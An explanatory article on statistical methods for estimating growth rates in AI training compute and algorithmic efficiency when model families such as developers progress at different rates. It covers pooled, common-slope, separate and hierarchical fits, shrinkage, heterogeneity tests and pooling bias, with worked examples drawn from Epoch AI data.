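# Fitting trends in AI training compute and algorithmic efficiency when model families progress at different rates

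## What is being measured, and what is a model family?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence often rest on two growth rates. One is the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which means that better methods and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Analysts usually estimate both rates from many models together, although the models come from developers, countries and product lines that may progress at different rates. According to *Our latest work*, the publications list of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by 4x a year in late 2026 and OpenAI's by 3x. A forecaster can fit one trend line to all the models, a separate line to each group, or something in between. The choice can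 change a forecast considerably, but it makes sense only once the quantities and groups are clearly defined.

### Training compute and how analysts estimate it

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes experiments, and media reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

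For a dense language model, in which every parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula uses only the active parameters.

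The formula is approximate. For the original 2017 Transformer, Epoch AI's *Estimation* adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives a higher figure, 9.6 × 10^18, from the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, mainly because some of the parameters are in look-up tables that need almost no arithmetic. An error of this size hardly matters when the trend spans many orders of magnitude.

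When analysts know the hardware but not the architecture, they estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large runs. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP to train, based on 2,500 days on one V100 chip, a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the same two methods as parameter-based and hardware-based.

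Developers of closed models often don't publish the inputs to either calculation. In those cases, Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,500 models, estimates compute from partial hardware details, leaks or benchmark scores. It labels each record by its likely error: within 3x either way for "Confident", 10x for "Likely" and about 30x for "Speculative". GPT-4's record is speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. An error of 30x is about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten), or two years of growth at the recent pace of the largest language models. Epoch AI advises leaving out estimates inferred from benchmark scores when studying how those scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

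The estimated growth rate of a small family can be far off even when the records are good. For example, suppose a family has two models released two years apart, each with a compute estimate accurate to within 3x at 90% confidence. If the errors are independent and compute truly grows 5x a year, the estimate can easily fall between about 2x and 11x a year.

### Why the trends are straight lines in the logarithm

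Compute grows by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better processors, and the effects of these multiply. Their logarithms add. Epoch AI checked this by comparing the product of the component trends with the trend in recorded training compute, and found no statistically significant difference. So if compute grows by a constant factor each year, the points lie around a line

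log10(F) = a + g × t,

where F is training compute, t is the date in years, a is the level and g is the growth in OOM a year. Logarithms also suit the errors, which come as factors ("within 3x"), and they stop the few largest models from dominating the fit.

The line may not stay straight. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI compared simple exponential growth with alternatives that allowed a change of pace, a jump or ever-faster growth. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, no alternative fit reliably better. For the ten largest models at each date, a line with a break around 2018 fit better than a straight one in every resampling of the data.

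The same rate appears in the literature in several forms. Growth of r-fold a year equals log10(r) orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and the doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by the rate in OOM a year.

| Growth a year | OOM a year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 16x |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 27x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 64x |
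| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 125x |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1,000x |

The 5x row is the current headline figure, which Epoch AI gives as the growth per year in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's 2024 report also estimated 5.0x a year for the largest language models after mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. This uncertainty compounds quickly, and over three years the interval becomes 30x to 390x.

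### Algorithmic efficiency, k and b

Measuring efficiency requires a performance measure that stays useful for longer than a single benchmark, since models soon reach the top of most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65.

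They then relate capability C to training compute F by a straight line:

C = k log F + b.

The logarithm is natural, so multiplying compute by ten adds 2.30 to log compute. The slope k, the return to compute, is the capability gained per unit of log compute when the training recipe stays fixed. If k is 0.2, ten times the compute adds 0.46 to capability. The model's algorithmic quality, b, is the capability that remains after subtracting the contribution of compute.

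Suppose b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same. Log F can then fall by Δb/k without changing C, so the compute required shrinks by a factor of exp(Δb/k). If Δb is 0.3 and k is 0.2, the factor is exp(1.5), or about 4.5x a year. Since k divides Δb inside an exponential, a modest error in k causes a large error in the efficiency rate.

On a graph of capability against log compute, a rise in b shifts the whole line upward, so small and large training runs save the same proportion of their compute. A rise in k makes the line steeper, so the saving depends on scale and no single number describes the efficiency gain. For example, suppose an old recipe has a k of 0.2, a new one has a k of 0.25, and the two are equally good at 10^20 FLOP. The old recipe needs about 3.2 times as much compute to match the new one trained with 10^22 FLOP, and 10 times as much to match it at 10^24 FLOP.

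Something like this seems to happen in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer with the older LSTM architecture in small training experiments. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Those runs are tiny by today's standards, so they are better evidence that k can change than of how much it has changed among large models. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for the effect and assumed it was absent.

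The term "algorithmic" is also too narrow for what b measures. b includes anything that improves a model without adding to its own training compute, such as cleaner data or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The saving looks so large because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out of their main analysis the distilled models they could identify.

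Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOM). Multiplying the two is valid only if efficiency gains are about the same at every scale.

### Four meanings of "family"

In its narrowest sense, a family is a set of models that share a training recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) requires the members to differ only in their number of parameters and training tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2, which Meta released in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper models its main capability measure as a straight line in log compute,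 with a separate slope and level for each family. These lines explained more than 90% of the variation within families.

Other analysts group models by developer. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI followed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, keeping only models that ranked among their own company's ten largest at some point. Epoch AI also compared countries, using the running top ten models inside and outside China. It labelled a model as developed in China if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters there, so a joint Chinese and American project would count as Chinese. Grouping by domain separates language models from, say, vision or game-playing systems. A few unusual models in a group can change the estimated growth rate considerably. When Epoch AI included two versions of the Go program AlphaGo among the frontier models, the estimated growth after 2018 fell from 4.2x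 to 3.3x a year.

Llama-2 70B belongs to a family under all four definitions, and the most useful definition depends on the quantity being estimated. Grouping models by a shared recipe is right for estimating k, because b is then the same for every member and differences in capability reflect compute. But models of different sizes in one release tend to come out together, so they provide almost no information about change over time. A developer's successive flagship models are spread over years, but their compute and recipe improve together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

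An invented example shows how severe this problem can be. A developer raises its training compute 25-fold in two years, and the capability of its best model rises by 1.1. If k is 0.2, compute accounts for 0.64 of the gain and b for 0.46, which implies efficiency growth of about 3.1x a year. If k is 0.3, compute accounts for 0.97, and efficiency grew by only about 1.25x a year. The two flagship models fit both values of k equally well. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by first estimating k within shared recipes, but this left them with little data. Their main analysis had three usable families, all Llama releases, with four models each.

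### A difference in level and a difference in rate

Suppose developer A's largest model used 10^25 FLOP and developer B's, at the same date, used 10^24. If both grow at 5x a year, they differ in level but not in growth rate, and B stays one order of magnitude (OOM) behind, a constant delay of about 17 months. If B instead grows at 10x a year while A stays at 5x, B gains 0.30 OOM on A each year and catches up after 3.3 years, even though the two cases look the same at the starting date.

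Mixing up the two can produce absurd results. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating the two models as successive points on one trend would imply that efficiency was improving 5x a month, or about 240 million-fold a year. The more sensible reading is that the two developers had different levels of efficiency at nearly the same time.

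### What the forecast is about

The right way to treat model families also depends on the quantity being estimated. For example, two developers might each train a model with 10^25 FLOP this year, while one's training compute grows 3x a year and the other's grows 10x.

Forecasting a particular model family requires that family's own level and rate of progress. Regardless of what its rival does, the slower developer will reach 9 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

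The frontier means the leading models at a given date, whoever makes them. In this example, it follows the faster developer to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when released, though another version of its definition uses the top five. The difference probably matters little for growth rates, which Epoch AI found to be fairly stable for any cut-off between one and twenty. It matters more that developers can enter or drop out of the frontier over time. Ho and colleagues instead use a frontier of capability, which consists of models that set a new best at release. The most capable model need not be the one with the most training compute, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 show.

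A total adds up all families. In the example, it grows 6.5x in the first year and 8.4x in the second, and its growth approaches 10x a year as the faster developer makes up more of the total. On a log scale, the total therefore curves upward even though each family's trend is a straight line. Actual totals can also grow at quite different rates from the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, half the growth factor for frontier training runs. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Regulators may care about another kind of total, the number of models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

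A family that does not yet exist, such as the models of a company founded next year, is the hardest to forecast. It has no level or rate to estimate, so the forecast has to come from how existing families vary. In the example, a forecast for a newcomer would need a range wide enough to include both developers' growth rates, because neither developer grows at their geometric mean of about 5.5x a year. Forecasting becomes easier once the newcomer has trained even one model. Choshen and colleagues found that a single model, combined with scaling estimates borrowed from other families, is sometimes enough to predict how a larger model with the same recipe will perform.

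## How do a single global rate, separate family rates and partial pooling work?

The four statistical models below differ in how much the estimate for one family uses information from the others. In each of them, y is the base-10 logarithm of an AI model's training compute, t is its release date in years, and the error is the distance of y from the trend line. M is the number of families, and the subscript f marks a quantity with a separate value for each family.

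| Model | Equation | Parameters | With five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | y = a + g t + error | 2 | 2 |
| Common-slope | y = a_f + g t + error | M + 1 | 6 |
| Separate fits | y = a_f + g_f t + error | 2M | 10 |
| Hierarchical | y = a_f + g_f t + error, where g_f comes from a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation tau | between M + 1 and 2M | 6 to 10 |

The counts leave out the typical size of the errors, which all four models also have to estimate.

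The pooled model assumes that a model's family makes no difference to its expected training compute. It treats any lasting gap between two developers as noise, which can bias the estimated rate if the mix of families changes over time.

The common-slope model gives each family its own level but assumes they all grow at the same rate, g. Only changes within families affect the estimate of g, so a family with a single model has no influence on it.

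Separate fits share no information between families. If a family has only two models, the fitted line passes exactly through both, which leaves no way to judge the error. If it has only one, the fit can't give a rate.

The hierarchical model lies between the common-slope model and separate fits. It assumes that families grow at different rates, but that these rates cluster around an average. Their spread is tau, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. If the average is 5x a year and tau is 0.1, about 90% of families grow by between 3.4x and 7.3x a year. If tau is 0.3, the range is 1.6x to 16x. The model also assumes that, before looking at the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect one family to grow faster than another. If there is a reason, such as a family's late start, it belongs in the model as a predictor.

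These ideas are much older than the AI data. *Efficient Inference in a Random Coefficient Regression Model* (Swamy, 1970) treated the coefficients of different units as draws from one distribution, and applied the method to the annual investment of eleven firms from 1935 to 1954. *Some Estimation Methods for a Random Coefficient Model* (Hsiao, 1975) let the coefficients vary over time as well as between units. For AI, that would allow for years when all developers speed up or slow down together.

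### The shrinkage rule

Suppose a family's own models give an estimated rate r with standard error s. The hierarchical model combines two pieces of information about the true rate g_f: it is probably within a few multiples of s of r, and within a few multiples of tau of the average g. If both distributions are normal, the most probable value of g_f is the one that minimises

(r − g_f)² / s² + (g_f − g)² / tau².

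Setting the derivative to zero gives (r − g_f) / s² = (g_f − g) / tau², and solving for g_f gives

partially pooled rate = w × r + (1 − w) × g, where w = tau² / (tau² + s²).

The weight w depends on how s, the noise in the family's own estimate, compares with tau, the true variation between families. If the two are equal, the pooled estimate lies halfway between the family's own rate and the average. A family with a long and regular record has a small s, so its pooled estimate stays close to its own rate. The estimate for a family with three scattered models moves most of the way to the average. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of s × √w, which is smaller than both s and tau.

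If tau is zero, w is zero and the hierarchical model becomes the common-slope model. If tau is very large, w is close to one and the results are close to those of separate fits. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes the same range in medical meta-analysis, where the groups are studies of a treatment. The parameter count in the table is a range because it depends on w. When all the families have the same s, their M rates count as about 1 + (M − 1) × w parameters. With five families and a w of 0.4, the rates count as about 2.6 parameters, compared with one in the common-slope model and five in separate fits.

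The derivation treats the average g as known, but in practice the analyst estimates it from the same families. The manual for Stata's *xtrc*, a command that fits Swamy's model, gives the estimate as a weighted average of the families' own rates. With a single coefficient, the weights are proportional to 1 / (tau² + s²). The family with the most precise rate dominates the average when tau is small, but the families count almost equally when tau is large. Any error in g carries over to the partially pooled rates, especially those that shrink most strongly toward g.

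### A worked case: OpenAI's flagship GPT models

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI fitted a trend to five flagship GPT models and found that their training compute grew 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the estimate is 1.04 a year, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.80. The 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error s is about 1.19 / 3.29, or 0.36 OOM a year.

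Now suppose that the average family grows 5x a year, or 0.70 OOM. The shrinkage rule gives these results:

| tau (OOM a year) | Weight on the GPT models' own rate | Partially pooled rate | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 5.3x | 3.7x to 7.6x |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 6.0x | 3.1x to 12x |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 6.9x | 2.9x to 16x |

Even with a tau of 0.3, more than half of the weight goes to the average. Five models with such a wide interval provide little evidence about whether the GPT series was growing at twice the usual pace.

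These figures are approximate because the published interval is skewed. It extends 0.76 OOM above the estimate and 0.44 OOM below it, and the average of 5x is below the estimate. Calculating s from the lower side alone gives 0.265, and the partially pooled rate becomes 5.5x for a tau of 0.1 and 7.7x for a tau of 0.3.

Shrinkage also can't correct a trend with the wrong shape. Epoch AI thought a slowing trend would fit the five models better than a straight line. It considered OpenAI's wider set of top models, whose training compute grew about 5x a year, more representative of the company.

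### Testing whether families grow at different rates

The most direct test compares the common-slope model with separate fits. Statisticians call it an interaction test because it asks whether the effect of the date depends on the family. If R_common and R_separate are the sums of squared errors in the two models and n is the number of AI models in the data, the test statistic is

F = [(R_common − R_separate) / (M − 1)] / [R_separate / (n − 2M)].

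The F statistic divides the improvement in fit per additional rate by the ordinary noise. It is close to one when the rates are equal, and large when they differ by more than noise can explain. *Validating Approximate Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* (2022) lists the conditions for this test, which include errors that are independent and have the same variance. Compute estimates often violate the equal-variance condition because some are far less certain than others.

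Swamy's test allows the errors to be larger in some families than in others. In the Stata manual's example, which uses 20 years of investment data from five companies, the test statistic is 604. It would be about 12 if the companies had equal coefficients. The test is unlikely to show such clear differences between families with five or ten AI models each.

**The Bayesian information criterion** (BIC) measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each parameter. It equals p × ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, and lower values are better. With 60 AI models in five families, separate fits have four more parameters than the common-slope model, so they have a lower BIC only if they raise 2 ln(L) by more than 4 × ln(60), or 16.4. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level requires an increase of only 9.5. The difference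 in rates can therefore be statistically significant even when the common-slope model has the lower BIC.

The trend with the better BIC can also predict less accurately. For Google DeepMind's largest models, Epoch AI found that a trend with a sudden jump had a BIC 34 points better than a straight line. But in cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out some models and predicts them from the rest, the straight line had the lower squared error, 1.37 against 1.50, and Epoch AI kept it. Epoch AI was comparing trend shapes, but the same conflict can arise when choosing between a common rate and separate family rates.

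**Cochran's Q** needs only each family's estimated rate and standard error, so it works with published results when the underlying data aren't available:

Q = sum over families of (r_f − r̄)² / s_f²,

where r̄ is the average of the rates, weighted by 1 / s_f². If all the true rates are equal, Q is M − 1 on average. Any excess gives an estimate of tau. When all families have the same s, the estimate is

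tau² = s² × (Q / (M − 1) − 1).

The intervals Epoch AI published in 2024 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI give a Q below 2, the value expected if the rates are equal. The estimated tau is therefore zero, but with only three developers, this is weak evidence that they grow at the same rate.

Q is also poor at detecting one unusual family among many ordinary ones, because it sums the deviations of all of them. *Detection Boundaries* examines this problem for several tests, including one that checks only whether the variance of the rates is zero. Suppose one of ten families grows faster than the rest and all ten have the same s. Q has an even chance of detecting the difference only if that family's rate is about 3.5 standard errors above the others. If the analyst had chosen that family before seeing the data and compared it with the other nine, about 2.1 standard errors would be enough.

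The variance test in *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity* (2025) has one restriction for each type of coefficient, while tests in Swamy's tradition have one for nearly every family.

Another approach is to leave out one family, estimate the shared rate from the others, and check how well that rate fits the omitted family. Ding (2026) did this for older methods such as random forests and linear regression in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*. For each method, Ding fitted curves of error against the number of training examples on up to 18 datasets. The datasets correspond to families here, and each curve's exponent corresponds to a family's rate.

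The Akaike information criterion, which is similar to the BIC but penalises each parameter by 2 points, favoured separate exponents for all six methods, by 65 to 908 points. Yet for five of the methods, a shared exponent explained almost as much of the variation, with a loss in R² of at most 0.011. When Ding left out one dataset at a time, the median loss was 0.007 to 0.012 for three methods and 0.035 for a fourth. So rates can differ detectably while a shared rate still describes each family well. But a small loss doesn't by itself show that a shared rate fits well. For the sixth method, lasso regression, the loss was practically zero because shared and separate exponents both explained only 3% of the variation.

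### How large a difference the data can reveal

The standard error of a family's rate depends on the scatter of its models around the trend and on how widely their dates are spread:

s = σ / √(sum of (t − t̄)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and t̄ is the average release date. The table below uses an invented σ of 0.5 OOM and evenly spaced releases. The last column shows how far apart the growth factors of two such families must be for the difference to equal two standard errors.

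| Models in each family | Years from first to last | s (OOM a year) | Ratio of growth factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.32 | 7.8x |
| 5 | 4 | 0.16 | 2.8x |
| 9 | 4 | 0.13 | 2.3x |
| 9 | 8 | 0.06 | 1.5x |

Doubling the span halves the standard error, while adding four models within the same four years reduces it by less than a fifth.

*Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) shows that limits of this kind apply to every method of analysis. The paper is about how income grows with city population and metabolism with body mass, but the mathematics also covers trends over time. Two slopes are distinguishable at two standard errors only if they differ by at least 2/√S, where S measures how much the explanatory variable changes within each system, relative to the noise. S grows with the cube of the length of the record if that variable grows steadily, observations arrive at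 a constant pace, and the errors don't persist for long.

A family's rate is much harder to estimate when errors persist from one model to the next. A developer that is above its trend with one model may well be above it with the next, because both models use the same data centre or budget. In the extreme case, the errors follow a random walk, where each deviation starts from the last one. The variance of the estimated rate is then inversely proportional to the time between the first and last releases, and adding models between them doesn't reduce it.

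Kirkley found errors close to a random walk in the incomes of 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. Treating those errors as independent gave a standard error 6.4 times too small. AI models may behave differently from cities, but if their errors are also correlated over time, treating them as independent would make ordinary fluctuations look like real differences between developers.

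Failing to find a difference between two families' growth rates therefore doesn't show that the rates are equal. If two families each have five models over four years, as in the table, and their true rates are 5x and 10x a year, the rates differ by 0.30 OOM a year. The standard error of the estimated difference is 0.22, so a test at the 5% level misses the difference about 73% of the time. Yet after three years, the faster family's training compute will have grown by a factor eight times as large as the slower family's.

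To show that two rates are close enough to treat as equal, the analyst has to set a maximum acceptable difference and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. *Validating Approximate Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* develops tests of approximate equality. In the example, even if the two estimated rates were identical, the 90% interval would still allow one growth factor to be 2.3 times the other.

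Estimating the spread across several families is also difficult. Kirkley derives the smallest spread that Q has an even chance of detecting, using a threshold equivalent to two standard errors. For families with equally precise rates, the formula gives these values:

| Number of families | Smallest detectable tau | If s is 0.15 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 × s | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.5 × s | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.1 × s | 0.17 |
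| 20 | 0.9 × s | 0.13 |

With three families, the true rates could vary by 0.3 OOM, enough to cover growth from 1.6x to 16x a year, and the Q test would still fail to detect the variation about half the time. Adding families improves detection slowly. Once there are many, it takes sixteen times as many to halve the smallest detectable tau. Halving s would also halve it, without adding any families.

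The mammal data in Kirkley's paper show that a positive finding can be fragile. Across 442 species in five orders, such as rodents and primates, the estimated spread in slopes was 0.10, well above the detection limit of 0.04. But related species tend to deviate from the trend in the same direction, and after Kirkley allowed for this, the estimated spread fell to about 0.04, no larger than the limit. The differences in level between the orders remained.

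### Choosing tau with three to five families

The shrinkage rule needs a value for tau, which is hard to estimate reliably from a handful of families. Suppose three families have estimated growth rates of 4x, 5x and 7x a year, each with an s of 0.15 OOM. The standard deviation of the three estimates is 0.12 OOM, less than noise alone would typically produce. Subtracting the noise variance gives a negative number, and a variance can't be negative, so the usual estimate of tau is zero and all three families get the same rate.

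Swamy already knew of this problem. The Stata manual describes a simple remedy, which is to leave out the subtraction. Tau is then 0.12 in this example, but this counts all the noise as real variation between families. The remedy works well with long records, where the noise is small, and poorly with short ones.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't require a single value of tau. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and averages the results over the values that remain plausible afterwards. With few families, the prior has a large influence. For example, the data from the five GPT models are only about 1.08 times as probable if tau is 0.1 as if it is 0.3, so they barely help to choose between 5.3x and 6.9x.

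Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior on tau, which makes all values equally likely, unless there are fewer than about five groups. In his example, which uses data on coaching programmes for a school test, the uniform prior gave reasonable results with eight schools. With only three, it left a long tail of implausibly large values of tau, which leads to too little shrinkage. With one or two groups, it doesn't give a valid answer.

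When there are few groups, Gelman suggests a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly. He advises against the inverse-gamma prior, then a common default, because when tau may be close to zero, the results depend heavily on an arbitrary setting. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for replacing the inverse-gamma with the half-Cauchy. A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favoured the half-normal, whose tail falls off much faster.

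The tail of the prior on tau matters for growth rates. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.2 OOM gives tau a 95% chance of being below 0.39 OOM. A half-Cauchy prior with the same scale raises that bound to 2.5 OOM. If tau were that large, one family's growth factor would commonly be hundreds of times another's, which is implausible for training compute. The half-normal is therefore the more sensible choice unless there is enough data that the prior's tail has little effect on the estimate.

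The scale still has to come from judgement or other data. With a half-normal prior, an average of 5x and an s of 0.36, the estimate for the GPT models is about 5.7x a year if the scale is 0.2 OOM and 6.8x if it is 0.5. Röver and colleagues, who study cases with two to five groups, warn that the results may largely reflect the prior. They consider overestimating tau less harmful than underestimating it, within reason, because it leads to less shrinkage and wider intervals. A forecaster with three families should therefore report results for several scales, including a deliberately large one.

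## When does pooling families bias a forecast?

The pooled model doesn't require choosing tau, but if families progress at different rates, its slope can have an error that more data won't fix. The size and direction of that error depend on when each family enters the data, its level at that point, and what is being forecast.

This invented example has two families and no noise, so every error comes from the method. The figures are base-10 logarithms of training compute in FLOP.

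| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Family B | – | – | 23.0 | 23.9 | 24.8 |

Family A gains 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 3.2x. Family B starts in year 2, 100 times lower than A, and gains 0.9 OOM a year, or 7.9x. A single line through all eight models rises 0.34 OOM a year, or 2.2x, which is slower than either family's growth. The common-slope model, which gives each family its own level, estimates 0.57 OOM a year, or 3.7x.

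If both families continue at their own rates, the forecasts for year 6 compare as follows:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| Pooled model | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Common-slope model | 27.3 | 25.6 |

The pooled forecast is 15 times too low for A and 6 times too low for B. It is below the 26.0 that A had already reached in year 4. The common-slope forecast is much better for A but 10 times too low for B. Neither model allows for B overtaking A in year 7, when both reach 27.5, because the pooled model has only one line and the common-slope model keeps B 1.67 OOM behind A in every year.

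### Where the pooled slope comes from

A pooled slope mixes the trends within families with the trend between them, which is the slope of a line through the families' average points. Family A averages 25.0 in year 2 and family B averages 23.9 in year 3, so this line falls by 1.1 OOM a year, although no developer's training compute is falling. The line falls only because the later family uses less compute on average.

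In general,

pooled slope = (sum over families of S_f × g_f + S_between × b) / (sum over families of S_f + S_between).

Here g_f is a family's own rate, b is the between-family slope, and S_f is the sum of squared differences between the family's release dates and their average. S_between is the same kind of sum for the families' average dates, with each family counted once per model. In the example, the formula gives:

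| Source of the slope | Slope | S | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Within B | 0.9 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Between A and B | −1.1 | 1.875 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Pooled | | 13.875 | 1 | 0.34 |

*DIRECT* (2026), which studies how the visual features of images and videos affect their audiences, credits this decomposition to Mundlak (1978). The data determine the weights, so the analyst doesn't choose them and may never see them. The paper also gives the error in the pooled slope, relative to the within-family slope, as the between-family weight times the difference between the between-family and within-family slopes. In the example, the error is 0.135 × (−1.1 − 0.57), or −0.23, which lowers the slope from 0.57 to 0.34. The error disappears only if the families have the same average date or the between-family and within-family slopes are equal.

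With three or more families, the line through the family averages has to weight each family by its number of models, as *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) shows. A developer with twenty recorded models therefore has much more influence on b than one with three. When analysts control for other variables, such as domain, the decomposition holds only if they adjust the whole data set before splitting it into within-family and between-family parts.

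B's level at entry has a large effect on the result. The next table changes only the size of B's first model, with both growth rates held fixed.

| B's first model (year 2) | Between-family slope | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | −4.1 | −0.06 |
| 23.0 | −1.1 | 0.34 |
| 24.7 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 25.0 (equal to A) | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 27.5 | 3.4 | 0.95 |

The pooled slope can be lower than both true rates, between them or higher than both, and it can even be negative. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the pooled line alone, but can find the between-family part by running one more regression to estimate the common slope and comparing the two slopes.

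In the extreme case, a data set has one model per family, so every S_f is zero and the whole slope comes from differences between families. Kirkley's formula for a snapshot of many cities also applies to models. The estimated slope equals the true slope plus Cov(level, x) / Var(x), where x is the explanatory variable, here the release date. If developers that enter later tend to have smaller budgets, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low. For American metropolitan areas, Kirkley found that income rises with population to the power of 1.071 across cities, but 1.013 within the same cities over time. The difference of about 0.06 is as large as the differences between the competing theories. A likely reason is that productive workers and businesses move to large cities, which raises income there even if growth itself has no effect.

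### The link to Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship reverses when groups are combined, as in the first row of the last table. Both families grow quickly, but the pooled line falls because B's models are late and very small.

The main example, with a pooled slope of 0.34, is milder because the direction doesn't change. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists related paradoxes. In the amalgamation paradox, the association in the combined data is weaker or stronger than in every group, as with the pooled slopes of 0.34 and 0.95. In Yule's association paradox, the combined data show a relationship that none of the groups has. For example, if A stayed at 25.0 and B at 23.0, with the same release dates as before, the pooled line would still fall by 0.27 OOM a year.

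The milder forms of this bias are probably more dangerous in forecasting because they are harder to notice. A negative slope would prompt a second look, since nobody would believe that training compute is shrinking, but growth of 2.2x a year looks plausible.

Despite the paradox, the pooled slope correctly describes how the average recorded model changes over time, including the effect of small developers arriving. But it doesn't measure a developer's growth rate, and extrapolating it assumes that new families will keep arriving at ever lower levels relative to the rest. B enters only once, so its entry can't keep lowering the slope after year 4.

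### Early estimates of growth in training compute

Published estimates of AI compute seem to include a real case. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute for 123 milestone systems. They found that a group of large-scale models emerged in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, with compute two to three orders of magnitude (OOM) above the existing trend. Up to 2022, compute grew about 0.4 OOM a year for the large-scale models and about 0.6 for the regular ones.

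Earlier analyses fitted a single trend to fewer systems, and their results conflicted. Amodei and Hernandez used 15 systems and estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.06 OOM a year. Lyzhov added seven later models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, or less than 0.15 OOM a year. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend.

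The slope decomposition suggests how this could happen. In data that end in 2018, the large-scale models appear late and sit far above the rest, like B entering at 27.5, so they make a single fitted line steeper than either group's own trend. After 2018, the jump has already happened, so it no longer adds to the slope. Small samples may also explain part of the gap.

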